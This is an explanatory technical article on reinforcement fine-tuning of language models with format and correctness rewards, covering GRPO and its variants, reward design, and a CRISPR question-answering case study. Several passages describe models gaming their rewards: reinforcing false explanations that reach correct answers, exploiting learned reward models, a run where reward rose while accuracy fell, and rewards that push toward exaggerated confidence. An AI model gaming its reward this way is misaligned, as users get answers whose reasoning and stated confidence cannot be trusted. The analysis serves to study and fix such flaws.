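# Reinforcement fine-tuning of language models with format and correctness rewards: accuracy and the quality of explanations

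## What reinforcement fine-tuning is and where it came from

Reinforcement fine-tuning is a way of training an existing language model for a task. The model attempts the task many times, a scoring rule grades each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. On specialist questions, the model usually writes an explanation and then an answer, and a program awards points if the layout is right and the answer matches the known one. The method is part of post-training, the work that makes a raw text predictor useful. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, divides post-training into supervised fine-tuning, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

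Reinforcement fine-tuning is attractive in medicine, law or biology because these fields have many questions with known answers and far fewer explanations written by specialists, which are slow and expensive to produce. But a doctor or biologist who uses the trained model will usually read its explanation too, and the reward does not depend on how good that explanation is.

### What fine-tuning changes

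A language model takes a text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software draws one token, appends it to the text, and repeats this to build an answer. The draw is normally random, so the same question can produce different answers. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are often billions of numbers, most of them in large matrices. Developers first set the weights by pretraining, which *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes as next-token prediction on large amounts of unlabelled text. Fine-tuning then adjusts the pretrained weights using far less data.

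Some companies keep their models' parameters, or weights, on their own servers and sell access. Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further, so a hospital or university group can do this on its own machines.

Training every weight takes a lot of memory because the software has to keep running statistics for each one. *LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which avoids most of this memory use by freezing each original matrix and training a small addition to it, the product of two thin matrices. If the original has $n_{in}$ inputs and $n_{out}$ outputs and the thin matrices have rank $r$, the addition has $r(n_{in}+n_{out})$ trainable numbers. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses a rank of 8. For a matrix with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, that means 65,536 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 1/256 as many. On GPT-3, which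 has 175 billion parameters, LoRA cut the number of trainable parameters 10,000-fold and GPU memory threefold. Across four models, it matched or beat full fine-tuning. Because LoRA only limits which numbers can change, it works with both supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning.

### Copying a text and trying for a score

A medical exam might include a question like this one. A man with long-standing alcohol dependence arrives confused, unsteady on his feet and unable to move his eyes normally. Which vitamin does he need urgently: (A) folate, (B) thiamine, (C) vitamin B12 or (D) vitamin K? The answer is B, because his signs suggest Wernicke's encephalopathy, a brain disorder caused by a lack of thiamine.

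Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needs the full text of the question, explanation and answer. Training raises the probability of each token in that text, given the tokens before it, so the model also learns to reproduce any mistakes in the explanation.

Reinforcement fine-tuning needs only the question and the correct letter, B. Suppose the model produces three outputs. The first identifies Wernicke's encephalopathy and answers B. The second also answers B, but justifies it with the false claim that thiamine speeds up the breakdown of alcohol in the blood. The third identifies Wernicke's encephalopathy but answers vitamin B12. A program that compares letters gives the first two outputs one point each and the third none. The update then makes both B outputs more likely, including the one with the false explanation.

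The mathematics of the two methods is closer than this description suggests. For a question $x$ and a given text $y^{*}$, SFT moves the parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y^{*} \mid x),$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model assigns to the text. Reinforcement learning, in the notation of *Sparsity Curse* (2026), maximises the expected reward $r(x,y)$ over outputs $y$ that the model itself samples, and its direction is

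$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big].$$

Reinforcement fine-tuning uses the same gradient term as supervised fine-tuning, but computes it on text the model itself generated and multiplies it by a reward. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, wrong outputs contribute nothing to the gradient, and the model in effect learns to imitate its own correct answers.

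So the model needs some successes to imitate. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the developer guide to the company's hosted service, says a model can't improve this way if its success rate on a task is 0% or it already gets the maximum score. The guide suggests starting with several dozen to a few hundred examples. Interconnects' *OpenAI's Reinforcement Finetuning and RL for the masses* explains that so few can be enough because reinforcement fine-tuning can return to the same few questions hundreds or thousands of times, with fresh attempts each time, while SFT usually passes over its data once or twice.

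### Why a program can check the answer and not the explanation

A multiple-choice letter or a number is correct if it matches the stored answer, and code counts as correct for training purposes if it passes the stored tests. The check takes a line or two of code and gives the same result every time. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* makes verifiable answers a condition for using the method.

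Explanations can't be scored by such a comparison, because a sound one can take many forms and a false one may share nearly all its words with a true one. In a worked example in OpenAI's guide, a model answers questions about a fictional company's security policy. Its output has two fields, each worth half the reward. The first holds "yes", "no" or "needs review" and is scored by an exact text comparison. The second holds a short explanation, and its score is the judgment of another language model, GPT-4o, whose prompt contains the full policy, a reference explanation and a five-level marking scheme.

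A model can guess a checkable answer. Random guessing is right a quarter of the time on a four-option question. OpenAI warns that lucky guesses earn rewards for incorrect reasoning, and advises users to split the answer classes more finely or turn multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones.

### From STaR to DeepSeek-R1

The simplest ancestor of the method is rejection sampling, which generates many outputs, discards those with wrong answers, and runs SFT on the rest. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned this into a loop in *STaR*. They gave GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, about ten worked examples and had it write a rationale and an answer for every training question. Where the answer was wrong, they supplied the correct one as a hint, asked for a rationale leading to it, and removed the hint from the training text. They fine-tuned the original model on the rationales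 that ended in correct answers, then repeated the process with the improved model. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday life, the resulting model scored 72.5%, against 60.0% for GPT-J fine-tuned to give answers directly. They also showed that filtering by correctness approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

They also recognized this weakness. Guessing alone gets 20% of such questions right regardless of the reasoning, and their appendix collects correct answers with faulty rationales. In one common pattern, the model asserts that its chosen option has the required property without explaining why. When they sampled more randomly to get more training data, correct answers with incorrect reasoning became more common and the resulting models were worse. They left how to filter out bad reasoning as an open problem.

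Their small test with readers was more encouraging. Twenty crowdworkers ranked rationales for questions that the model had answered correctly both before and after training, and were 30% more likely to rank the trained model's version higher (p = .039). They also preferred the trained model's rationales to ones written by people, which Zelikman and colleagues took as a sign that good explanations are hard to get from people, not that the model had reached human-level quality. Because these were lay readers judging easy questions, the result is weak evidence for fields where readers need training to spot errors.

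Chatbot developers, meanwhile, were already using reinforcement learning, but with a learned reward. People ranked outputs, and developers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings. *Tulu 3* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, kept the training objective but replaced the reward model with a verification function for tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the outcome. It named the approach "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces the idea to both *Tulu 3* and *DeepSeekMath*, a paper from earlier in 2024.

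In December 2024 OpenAI announced reinforcement fine-tuning as a research programme for outside users, and recommended it for tasks with an easily graded "correct" answer in fields such as law, healthcare and finance. Interconnects, whose author had worked on *Tulu 3*, called OpenAI's method and the one used in *Tulu 3* "extremely similar". According to VentureBeat, OpenAI later opened the service to software developers generally, with a small reasoning model, o4-mini.

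The largest demonstration came from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* appeared in January 2025, and Nature published it that September as Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. The team trained a model called R1-Zero from a pretrained base with no SFT beforehand. They rewarded it for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning inside the required tags, "without imposing constraints on the reasoning process itself". They used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that scores each output against others for the same question. Average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

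R1-Zero's unconstrained reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese midway. For R1, the model meant for general use, Guo and colleagues first ran SFT on thousands of readable example traces, then added a reward for keeping to one language. That reward made the reasoning easier to follow but slightly lowered performance. They also chose not to use learned reward models on reasoning tasks, because they had observed that a model finds ways to exploit them during large-scale training.

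DeepSeek released the weights, and specialist versions followed quickly. In medicine alone, Ren and colleagues list Lingshu, Baichuan-M2, BioMed-R1, EHR-R1 and MedResearcher-R1 as models trained with GRPO. Many medical projects start with SFT and then add reinforcement learning, but AlphaMed was trained without example traces, using rule-based rewards on multiple-choice questions. Ren and colleagues also tested representative medical models on decisions drawn from real hospital data and found accuracy far below exam level, which is a reason to be cautious about how much multiple-choice gains matter in practice.

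### Models and services in late 2026

OpenAI is closing its own fine-tuning service in stages. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026, and active customers cannot start new jobs from 6 January 2027. The page also gives 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for o4-mini, the only model that the guide lists for reinforcement fine-tuning. In April, Microsoft (2026) was still expanding o4-mini training on its own cloud, where reinforcement fine-tuning was one of the methods offered.

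Hosted training of open-weight models is faring better. In *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs* (2026), AWS announced support for Alibaba's Qwen models and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* offers SFT or reinforcement learning on Qwen and two other Chinese model families, GLM and Kimi. According to *One Year of Tinker* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab was still adding features to Tinker, a training service for which users supply their own data and reward functions, a year after its launch.

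Groups with their own hardware have ready-made software as well. Waters (2026), in *GRPO fine-tuning on Red Hat OpenShift AI*, explains how to train Qwen3-4B, a small model by current standards, to call software tools correctly. Anthony (2026), in *Model fine-tuning on Kubernetes*, describes OpenRL, which a Google team built to run the training loop on Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing clusters of computers. Lambert cautions that complete post-training at the frontier is becoming too expensive for most groups. Most domain projects instead try to teach a small model one specialist task, which is much less demanding.

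### What happens to the reasoning in between

In the thiamine example, a sound explanation and a false one received the same reward. The usual update also doesn't distinguish good steps from bad ones within a single output. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that GRPO and similar methods give every token in a response the same advantage, a number derived from the reward that determines whether training makes the token more or less likely, and how strongly. A false step on the way to a correct answer is therefore reinforced as much as the answer.

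A reward for correct answers should favour sound reasoning over many questions, because sound reasoning should reach the right answer more often than unsound reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues state that assumption openly. It held up well in arithmetic, where a wrong step nearly always spoiled the result. It is weaker where there are only a handful of options and word association will often pick the right one, as in much specialist question-answering. Accuracy figures cannot show whether the reasoning was sound. Sim and Chen (2025), in *Critique of impure reason*, distinguish the outcome of reasoning from the logic that leads to it, and find that the vast majority of work on medical models examines only the outcome.

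Rewarding only the format and the answer leaves open what happens to the reasoning between them. "Explanation quality" covers at least four questions, and a model may do well on some while failing others.

1. Are the steps true and informative? "Thiamine speeds up the breakdown of alcohol" is false. "He needs the vitamin he lacks, and that is thiamine" is true and tells the reader almost nothing.
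2. Does the answer depend on the steps? A model might arrive at B from the words "alcohol" and "confused" alone and then produce a faultless textbook paragraph. Researchers use the word faithfulness for the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the answer.
3. Can a reader check the steps? Thousands of tokens in two languages may contain a valid argument that nobody has the time to find.
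4. Do experts find the steps sound? A neurologist may accept every sentence about Wernicke's encephalopathy and still object that the explanation never considers what else could cause the same signs.

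## How a format and correctness reward changes the model

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, the algorithm used to train DeepSeek-R1 and many specialist models. GRPO is a variant of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older reinforcement learning algorithm, that needs less compute. PPO trains a second network, typically about as large as the language model itself, to estimate how much reward to expect, and reinforces outputs whose reward exceeds the estimate. GRPO drops the second network and instead uses the average reward of the model's several answers to the same question as the estimate.

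### One update

For each question in a batch, the software goes through these steps.

1. It samples a group of outputs from the current model. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question, while the two small medical projects described below used four.
2. It searches each output for the tags that should enclose the explanation and the answer, and extracts the text between the answer tags.
3. It awards format points if the tags are in place and correctness points if the extracted answer matches the stored one.
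4. It compares each output's reward with the rest of the group to get the advantage.
5. It adjusts the weights so that every token in an output with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and every token in an output with a negative advantage less likely.

If the $G$ outputs in a group earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of output $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

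where std is the standard deviation.

### A worked example

Suppose the thiamine question is worth 2 points for the correct letter and 1 for the required layout, as in the gene-editing study described in the next section. The model writes four outputs. One gives the correct answer, B, in the right layout and gets 3 points. Two have the right layout but give the wrong vitamin, so they get 1 point each. The last has the wrong answer and the wrong layout and gets 0. The mean is 1.25 and the standard deviation is about 1.09, which gives the advantages in the first row below.

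| Rewards in the group | Advantages | What becomes more likely |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 1, 0 | +1.61, −0.23, −0.23, −1.15 | The correct output |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 | Three wrong answers in the right layout |
| 3, 3, 1, 0 | +0.96, +0.96, −0.58, −1.35 | Both correct outputs |
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | Nothing |

No output in the second group is correct, but the model still learns the format from it. The three well-formatted outputs have rewards above the group average, so training makes them more likely, including the wrong explanations in them. In the first group, outputs with the same reward of 1 have a slightly negative advantage because a correct output raises the average.

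Suppose the third group contains the three outputs from the earlier thiamine example, all in the right layout, and a fourth that earns no reward. The two that answer B both get +0.96, although one of them relies on a false claim about alcohol. The one that identifies Wernicke's encephalopathy but picks vitamin B12 gets −0.58, so this update makes its true sentences less likely and the false claim more likely.

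The model learns nothing from four outputs that all get the same reward, whether they are all perfect or all useless. A model that never produces the right tags therefore can't learn them from a format reward, and first needs an example in the prompt or a short round of SFT. The format point also stops having an effect once the model has learned the layout, because when all four outputs earn the point, subtracting the mean removes it. For example, rewards of 3, 3, 1, 1 give the same advantages as 2, 2, 0, 0.

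### The clipped objective and the KL penalty

Step 5 follows the gradient of an objective that *DeepSeekMath* sets out. In the notation used so far, with $x$ for the question and $y_i$ for the $i$-th output, each output contributes an amount $J_i$, and the objective is the average of these amounts over the group and over many questions:

$$J_i=\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\big(S_{i,t}-\beta D_{i,t}\big),$$

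where $S_{i,t}$ is the smaller of $A_i\rho_{i,t}$ and $A_i\bar\rho_{i,t}$. A clip function turns the ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ into $\bar\rho_{i,t}$. Before clipping, the ratio is

$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{p_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}{p_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}.$$

Here $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in the output, $y_{i,t}$ is its $t$-th token, and $y_{i,<t}$ are the tokens before it. The model that generated the outputs assigns the probabilities $p_{\text{old}}$, and the model being trained assigns $p_\theta$. The ratio of these probabilities, $\rho_{i,t}$, starts at 1 and changes as training updates the weights.

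The clip function holds the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, commonly with $\varepsilon = 0.2$. At that setting, the objective stops growing once a token with a positive advantage becomes 1.2 times as likely as it was when the model wrote it, or once a token with a negative advantage becomes 0.8 times as likely. This prevents several updates on the same batch from changing the model too much based on a few samples. *DeepSeekMath* made only one update per batch, so the ratio was still 1 when the software computed the gradient, and the clip had no effect.

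The last term is the KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, here the current model's from that of a frozen reference model, usually the one that training started from. With $u = p_{\text{ref}}/p_\theta$ for the token in question, the estimate is

$$D_{i,t} = u - \log u - 1,$$

which is 0 when the two models agree and positive otherwise. If the reference model gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the current model gives it 0.4, then $u = 0.5$ and the estimate is about 0.19. The weight $\beta$ sets how much this counts; *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04.

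The penalty applies to every token regardless of the output's score, so it is the only part of the objective that affects the explanation independently of the answer. It discourages the model from abandoning the way it wrote before training, but it cannot make an explanation true. Many later projects leave it out. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that the penalty mainly served to keep a model close to the kind of text on which a learned reward model is accurate, and that a program comparing answers has no such limits. Their argument does not apply to the explanation, which such a program does not check.

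### Corrections in Dr. GRPO and DAPO

Liu and colleagues found two biases in GRPO, both caused by a division. The first comes from the factor $1/|y_i|$, which divides an output's advantage by its length in tokens. With an advantage of −1, each token of a 100-token wrong answer gets a weight of −0.01, and each token of a 1,000-token wrong answer gets −0.001. GRPO therefore penalises long wrong answers less per token, and the model drifts towards them. Among correct answers, the same factor favours short ones.

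The second division, by the group's standard deviation, gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never gets right, because rewards in those groups vary little. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calculated this effect for 215,608 mathematics problems, using the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B solves each one. The division raised very easy and very hard problems' share of the training signal from 13.9% to 24.7%.

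Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", removes both divisions. Liu and colleagues used it to train a small Qwen model on competition mathematics, and the model's wrong answers were substantially shorter than under GRPO, with no loss of accuracy. They conclude that the bias partly explains the steady growth in output length during R1-Zero-style training, which many had read as a sign of deeper reasoning. Longer explanations after training are therefore weak evidence that the explanations are more careful.

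Removing the standard deviation also gives correctness more weight relative to format. Under Dr. GRPO, the correct output in the group with rewards 3, 1, 1, 0 has an advantage of 1.75, seven times the 0.25 for a well-formatted wrong output in the group with rewards 1, 1, 1, 0. Under GRPO, the advantages are 1.61 and 0.58, a ratio of less than three.

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, deals with problems that appear in long training runs. The researchers first trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters using plain GRPO. It scored 30% on the 2024 AIME, well below the 47% DeepSeek had reported for the same base model. The researchers then added their changes one at a time.

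| Change | Problem it addresses | AIME score |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain GRPO) | | 30 |
| Ignore outputs that hit the length limit | Sound reasoning could earn a penalty just for being long | 36 |
| Raise the upper clip limit from 1.2 to 1.28 | Outputs in a group become nearly identical | 38 |
| Add a penalty that grows near the length limit | Outputs run too long | 41 |
| Weight all tokens equally | Tokens in long outputs count for less | 42 |
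| Resample groups that are all right or all wrong | Such groups give no gradient | 50 |

DAPO raises the upper clip limit because a limit of 1.2 mainly holds back unusual continuations, and the model settles early on a few ways of answering. Under that limit, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the clip takes effect, while one at 0.9 can rise to 1. Each gain in the table depends partly on the order in which the team added the changes. DAPO also drops the KL penalty. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) starts from DAPO's four techniques, counting the two length measures as one.

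The last change would discard useful groups if the reward also covered format. DAPO's basic reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, with nothing for layout, so the model can learn nothing from a group without a correct answer. With 2 points for correctness and 1 for format, the same filter would discard the group with rewards 1, 1, 1, 0, from which the model could have learned the layout.

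### Layout points and simple sums

Developers reward layout mainly because the program has to find the answer before it can check it. But an unfamiliar layout can lower a model's accuracy. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on five mathematics benchmarks before any reinforcement learning. It averaged 33.1% when given only the question and 7.9% with DeepSeek's template, which asks for reasoning and answer in separate tags. After reinforcement learning, it averaged about 40% with either prompt. Training added about 32 points to the template score, but most of that gain restored an ability the template had disrupted. This is one reason why a control model trained on format alone, discussed with the accuracy results, is a useful comparison.

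The simplest way to combine the two rewards is to add them, as in the worked example. The sum does not depend on what the explanation tags contain. If B is correct, an output that answers B gets the full 3 points even if the tags are empty or hold a stock sentence such as "After weighing each option carefully, the evidence favours B". Guessing among four options in the right layout earns 1.5 points on average, half the maximum. Writing out the reasoning often helps the model find the answer, which keeps explanations from shrinking to nothing. Where the model can answer just as well from memory, an explanation no longer raises the reward, and GRPO's bias towards short correct outputs tends to shorten it.

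Some developers add a rule about the length or form of the explanation. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined a model trained with a threshold of three lines in the thinking tags. If the model had been padding to get the reward, its outputs should have clustered just above the threshold. On 1,319 school arithmetic problems, it wrote 6.13 lines on average, and its correct outputs had more lines and more arithmetic steps than its incorrect ones. This is reasonable evidence against padding in this case, but it doesn't show whether the lines were true, and working through the steps helps a great deal in arithmetic.

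### Tiers and gates

When the format and correctness rewards are added together, the model can make up for a loss in one with a gain in the other. *Deciphering Trajectory-Aided LLM Reasoning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead assigns a fixed reward to each combination. In the right format, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. In the wrong format, a correct answer earns −0.5 and a wrong answer earns −1. (The paper's description in words gives −1 for a correct answer in the wrong format too, but both values are lower than the reward for a wrong answer in the right format.) The table compares this scheme with a simple sum for a group with one output of each kind, assuming that the program can find a correct letter outside its tags.

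| Output | Sum: reward | Sum: advantage | Tiers: reward | Tiers: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, right format | 3 | +1.34 | 1 | +1.52 |
| Wrong, right format | 1 | −0.45 | 0 | +0.17 |
| Correct, wrong format | 2 | +0.45 | −0.5 | −0.51 |
| Wrong, wrong format | 0 | −1.34 | −1 | −1.18 |

Tiers reverse the signs of the two middle outputs, so training discourages a correct answer with a missing tag and mildly encourages a wrong answer with all its tags. Tiers correct the layout quickly, and the model gains nothing by ignoring it. But a model that cannot solve a question still does best by guessing inside the right tags, whatever explanation it gives, if any.

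Strict format rules also cause some correct answers to be marked wrong. In the arithmetic experiments above, one model trained on only three reward functions often put correct answers in the wrong tag. Its accuracy rose by 9.2 percentage points when the researchers accepted the answer wherever it appeared. For five models trained on more reward functions, the gain was 1.2 to 2.0 points.

Adding parts to a reward increases the risk that the model learns to earn the easy points at the expense of correct answers. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of training small models on one or a few graphics cards, describes a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Verma's remedy is a correctness gate. In its simplest form, a gate awards the secondary points only when the answer is correct, so layout or good behaviour cannot compensate for a wrong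 answer. However, if all four answers in a group are wrong, they all earn 0, and the model learns nothing about layout from that group. A gate therefore suits a model that has already learned the format, for example through SFT. It doesn't protect the quality of the explanation either, because a correct answer earns the secondary points whether it came from a lucky guess or a sound argument.

### Several objectives at once

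DrugReasoner is a specialist model whose reward has five parts. Ghaffarzadeh-Esfahani, Motahharynia and colleagues (2026), in *DrugReasoner*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict whether a small molecule is an approved drug. The prompt lists computed properties of the molecule, such as its weight and number of rings, alongside those of the five most similar approved and five most similar unapproved molecules. The model writes an explanation, a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Its reward adds up as follows:

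- 2 points for the correct label
- up to 0.75 for the six opening and closing tags, at 0.125 each
- 0.5 for approximately following the overall layout
- 0.5 for "interpretability"
- up to 2 for a confidence score that suits the outcome

The interpretability points depend only on whether the label is one of the two permitted words. No part of the reward depends on what the explanation contains, so a response with a boilerplate explanation could earn the full 5.75 points. A model that guessed between the two labels at random, with perfect layout and high stated confidence, would earn 3.75 points on average, nearly two-thirds of the maximum.

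The confidence points are also flawed, because they reward high confidence even when the model is unsure. A correct label earns 2 points with a confidence of at least 0.7, 1 point with a confidence from 0.4 up to 0.7, and nothing below that. A wrong label earns 0, 0.5 and 1 point in the same three ranges. If the model has a probability $q$ of being right, high confidence earns $2q$ on average, moderate confidence $0.5 + 0.5q$, and low confidence $1 - q$. High confidence therefore earns the most whenever $q$ is above one-third. With only two labels, the model can always pick one that is at least 50% likely to be right, so high confidence is always its best option. Its stated confidence settled at 0.87 towards the end of training, while its accuracy was 73%.

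Ghaffarzadeh-Esfahani and colleagues say that DrugReasoner's explanations make it more transparent, but they report no test of whether the explanations are accurate. As evidence that the reasoning helps prediction, they compare DrugReasoner with XGBoost, a conventional machine-learning method, applied directly to a numerical encoding of the molecules. They use AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random approved drug above a random unapproved one, for which 0.5 is chance. XGBoost did better on the main test set (0.785 against 0.725) and much worse on an outside set (0.551 against 0.728), but the outside set had only 25 drugs, so a few different predictions could change that result. When they removed the similar molecules from the prompt, DrugReasoner's AUC on the main test set fell to 0.500. This shows that its predictions depend on the comparisons with similar molecules, but not that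 writing an explanation improves them.

Adding many parts into one total also discards information. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves that GRPO cannot distinguish outputs with equal totals, even when their parts differ. If correctness and format were worth 1 point each, a correct answer in the wrong format would get the same advantage as a wrong answer in the right format. Dividing by the standard deviation discards more information. *GDPO* (2026) points out that two outputs with totals of 0 and 1 get the same advantages as two with totals of 0 and 2, although the second gap is twice as large.

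GDPO instead computes a separate advantage for each part of the reward, adds these up, and rescales the sums across the batch. In the worked example with rewards 3, 1, 1, 0, the correctness points are 2, 0, 0, 0 and the format points are 1, 1, 1, 0. Their advantages add up to +2.31, 0, 0 and −2.31 before rescaling, so well-formatted wrong answers are neither encouraged nor discouraged. Because each part is normalised separately, making correctness worth 2 points and format worth 1 has no effect, and a developer who wants correctness to count for more has to weight the advantages instead. The method is not guaranteed to help, and Verma's chapter on it is titled "The Per-Channel Idea That Failed".

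### A reward on a stated probability

In some fields a probability is more useful than a label. Luebbert, Ektefaie and colleagues (2025), in *Pandemic-Potential Viruses are a Blind Spot for Frontier Open-Source LLMs*, worked with records from Nigerian hospitals, where staff must decide whether to isolate a patient before test results arrive. They used GRPO to train Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model from Google, to state the probability $p$ that a patient's illness is viral. With $y = 1$ for a viral illness and $y = 0$ otherwise, the reward is

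$$R=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh\tfrac{m}{2}+1\right),\qquad m=(2y-1)\big(\log(p+\epsilon)-\log(1-p+\epsilon)\big),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents the logarithm of zero. Apart from that constant, the formula simplifies to the probability that the model gave to the true outcome: $p$ if the illness was viral and $1-p$ if it was not.

This reward encourages exaggerated probabilities. Suppose that 60% of patients with a certain set of symptoms have a virus. Stating 0.6 gives an average reward of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Stating 0.95 gives 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59, and stating 1 gives 0.60. The best strategy is always to state 0 or 1, whichever is closer to the true probability. Luebbert and colleagues found that the trained model mostly gave probabilities near 0.05 or 0.95, which they attribute to the reward.

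Training raised the AUC from 0.42 to 0.66 and accuracy from 26% to 68%. The starting point was unusually low because the untrained model called almost every case viral. Only 481 of the 1,829 labelled cases were viral, so always answering "non-viral" would be right about 74% of the time. A random forest, a standard statistical method, reached 79% accuracy and an AUC of 0.84 on the same task. The team did not train a comparison model with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so we don't know what the reward added over SFT.

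The exaggeration, at least, can be remedied with a scoring rule that gives the highest average reward for stating an honest probability. One such rule subtracts the squared error from 1. In the 60% example, the average reward is 0.76 for stating 0.6 and 0.64 for stating 0.95.

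## A complete case: training on gene-editing discussions

CRISPR is a gene-editing technique in which a short guide RNA leads an enzyme such as Cas9 to a chosen place in the DNA, where the enzyme cuts. In 2013 Feng Zhang's laboratory at the Broad Institute of MIT and Harvard set up a public mailing list where researchers could ask each other why a CRISPR experiment had failed or which materials to order. *Genome-Bench* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) turned eleven years of the list into 3,332 multiple-choice questions. A week later a longer version, *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (Yin, Qu and colleagues, 2025), added experiments that trained five small open-weight models on those questions.

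The team used the plain format and correctness reward, compared the result with SFT, and asked specialists to judge the explanations as well as the answers.

### From a mailing list to multiple-choice questions

The archive contained about 4,000 discussion threads. The team processed them in four stages, and OpenAI's GPT-4 models did most of the writing.

1. **Extraction.** GPT-4 Turbo took each thread and pulled out questions, the answers that experts had given, and the context, such as what the person asking had already tried.
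2. **Conversion.** GPT-4o merged the context into the question so that it made sense on its own. It then received the question with the correct answer and wrote five options, one of them true and four meant to be credible but wrong. The team shuffled the options.
3. **Formatting.** The expert's answer went into explanation tags and the correct letter into answer tags.
4. **Filtering.** The team removed duplicates, more than 180 pairs without a real answer, and posts that were vague or off-topic, such as general pleas for help.

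This left 2,671 questions for training and 661 for testing.

The explanations in this dataset come from specialists, but some only restate the answer. One training question is whether part of the carrier DNA used to modify a plant might end up in the plant's genome. The correct option is that it typically does, and the text in the explanation tags repeats this in slightly different words. Researchers replying to colleagues often give a usable answer without an argument for it. *An Empirical Analysis of Fine-Tuning Large Language Models on Bioinformatics Literature* (2026) describes a similar problem with BioStarsGPT, a model fine-tuned on about 144,000 samples from another science forum. Many of the forum's answers were brief or incomplete, and the model's answers were minimal too.

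### What the models were rewarded for

As in the thiamine example, the reward was 2 points for the correct letter and 1 for the layout, which here was an explanation section followed by an answer section, with no other text.

Yin and colleagues started from instruction-tuned models, which can already follow formatting instructions, so they needed no cold start. They sampled four outputs per question and went through the training set twice, generating about 21,000 outputs per model. The KL penalty had a weight of 0.005, an eighth of the weight in *DeepSeekMath*, so it held the models less tightly to their original behaviour.

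The reinforcement fine-tuning did not use the experts' explanations, and the reward never compares the model's explanation with the expert's. Only the SFT models that the team trained for comparison learned from the text in the explanation tags. The experts' reasoning could influence the reinforcement fine-tuned models only through the correct answer letter, although the paper presents its method as learning to reason from expert discussions.

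### Accuracy on new questions

All five models improved by a wide margin on the 661 test questions.

| Model | Before (%) | After (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.9 | 76.9 | 18.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48.4 | 65.7 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 57.6 | 72.9 | 15.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.0 | 71.1 | 15.1 |
| Phi-4-mini | 62.2 | 74.3 | 12.1 |

The average gain is 15.6 points. Sampling error on a test of this size is about 3 points either way, so gains this large can't be due to chance. Some of the improvement may come from better formatting, because the evaluation treated outputs without the required tags as invalid.

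After training, Qwen2.5-7B scored higher than GPT-4o (69.0%) and GPT-4.1 (73.8%), about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet (76.4%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (77.5%), and slightly below DeepSeek-R1 (79.0%). These were strong models in spring 2025, but none had been trained on the Genome-Bench questions, so the comparison reflects the benefit of training on this kind of question more than it reflects general knowledge of biology.

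Reinforcement fine-tuning also beat SFT on the same questions by more than 10 points. The difference was clearest in the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. After SFT, it answered 68.84% of the training questions correctly but only 50.23% of the test questions, less than 2 points better than with no training. It had largely memorised the training set. A small model can memorise a few thousand short texts without learning anything that carries over to new questions. Reinforcement fine-tuning gives the model no fixed text to memorise, and the gap between training and test accuracy did not appear.

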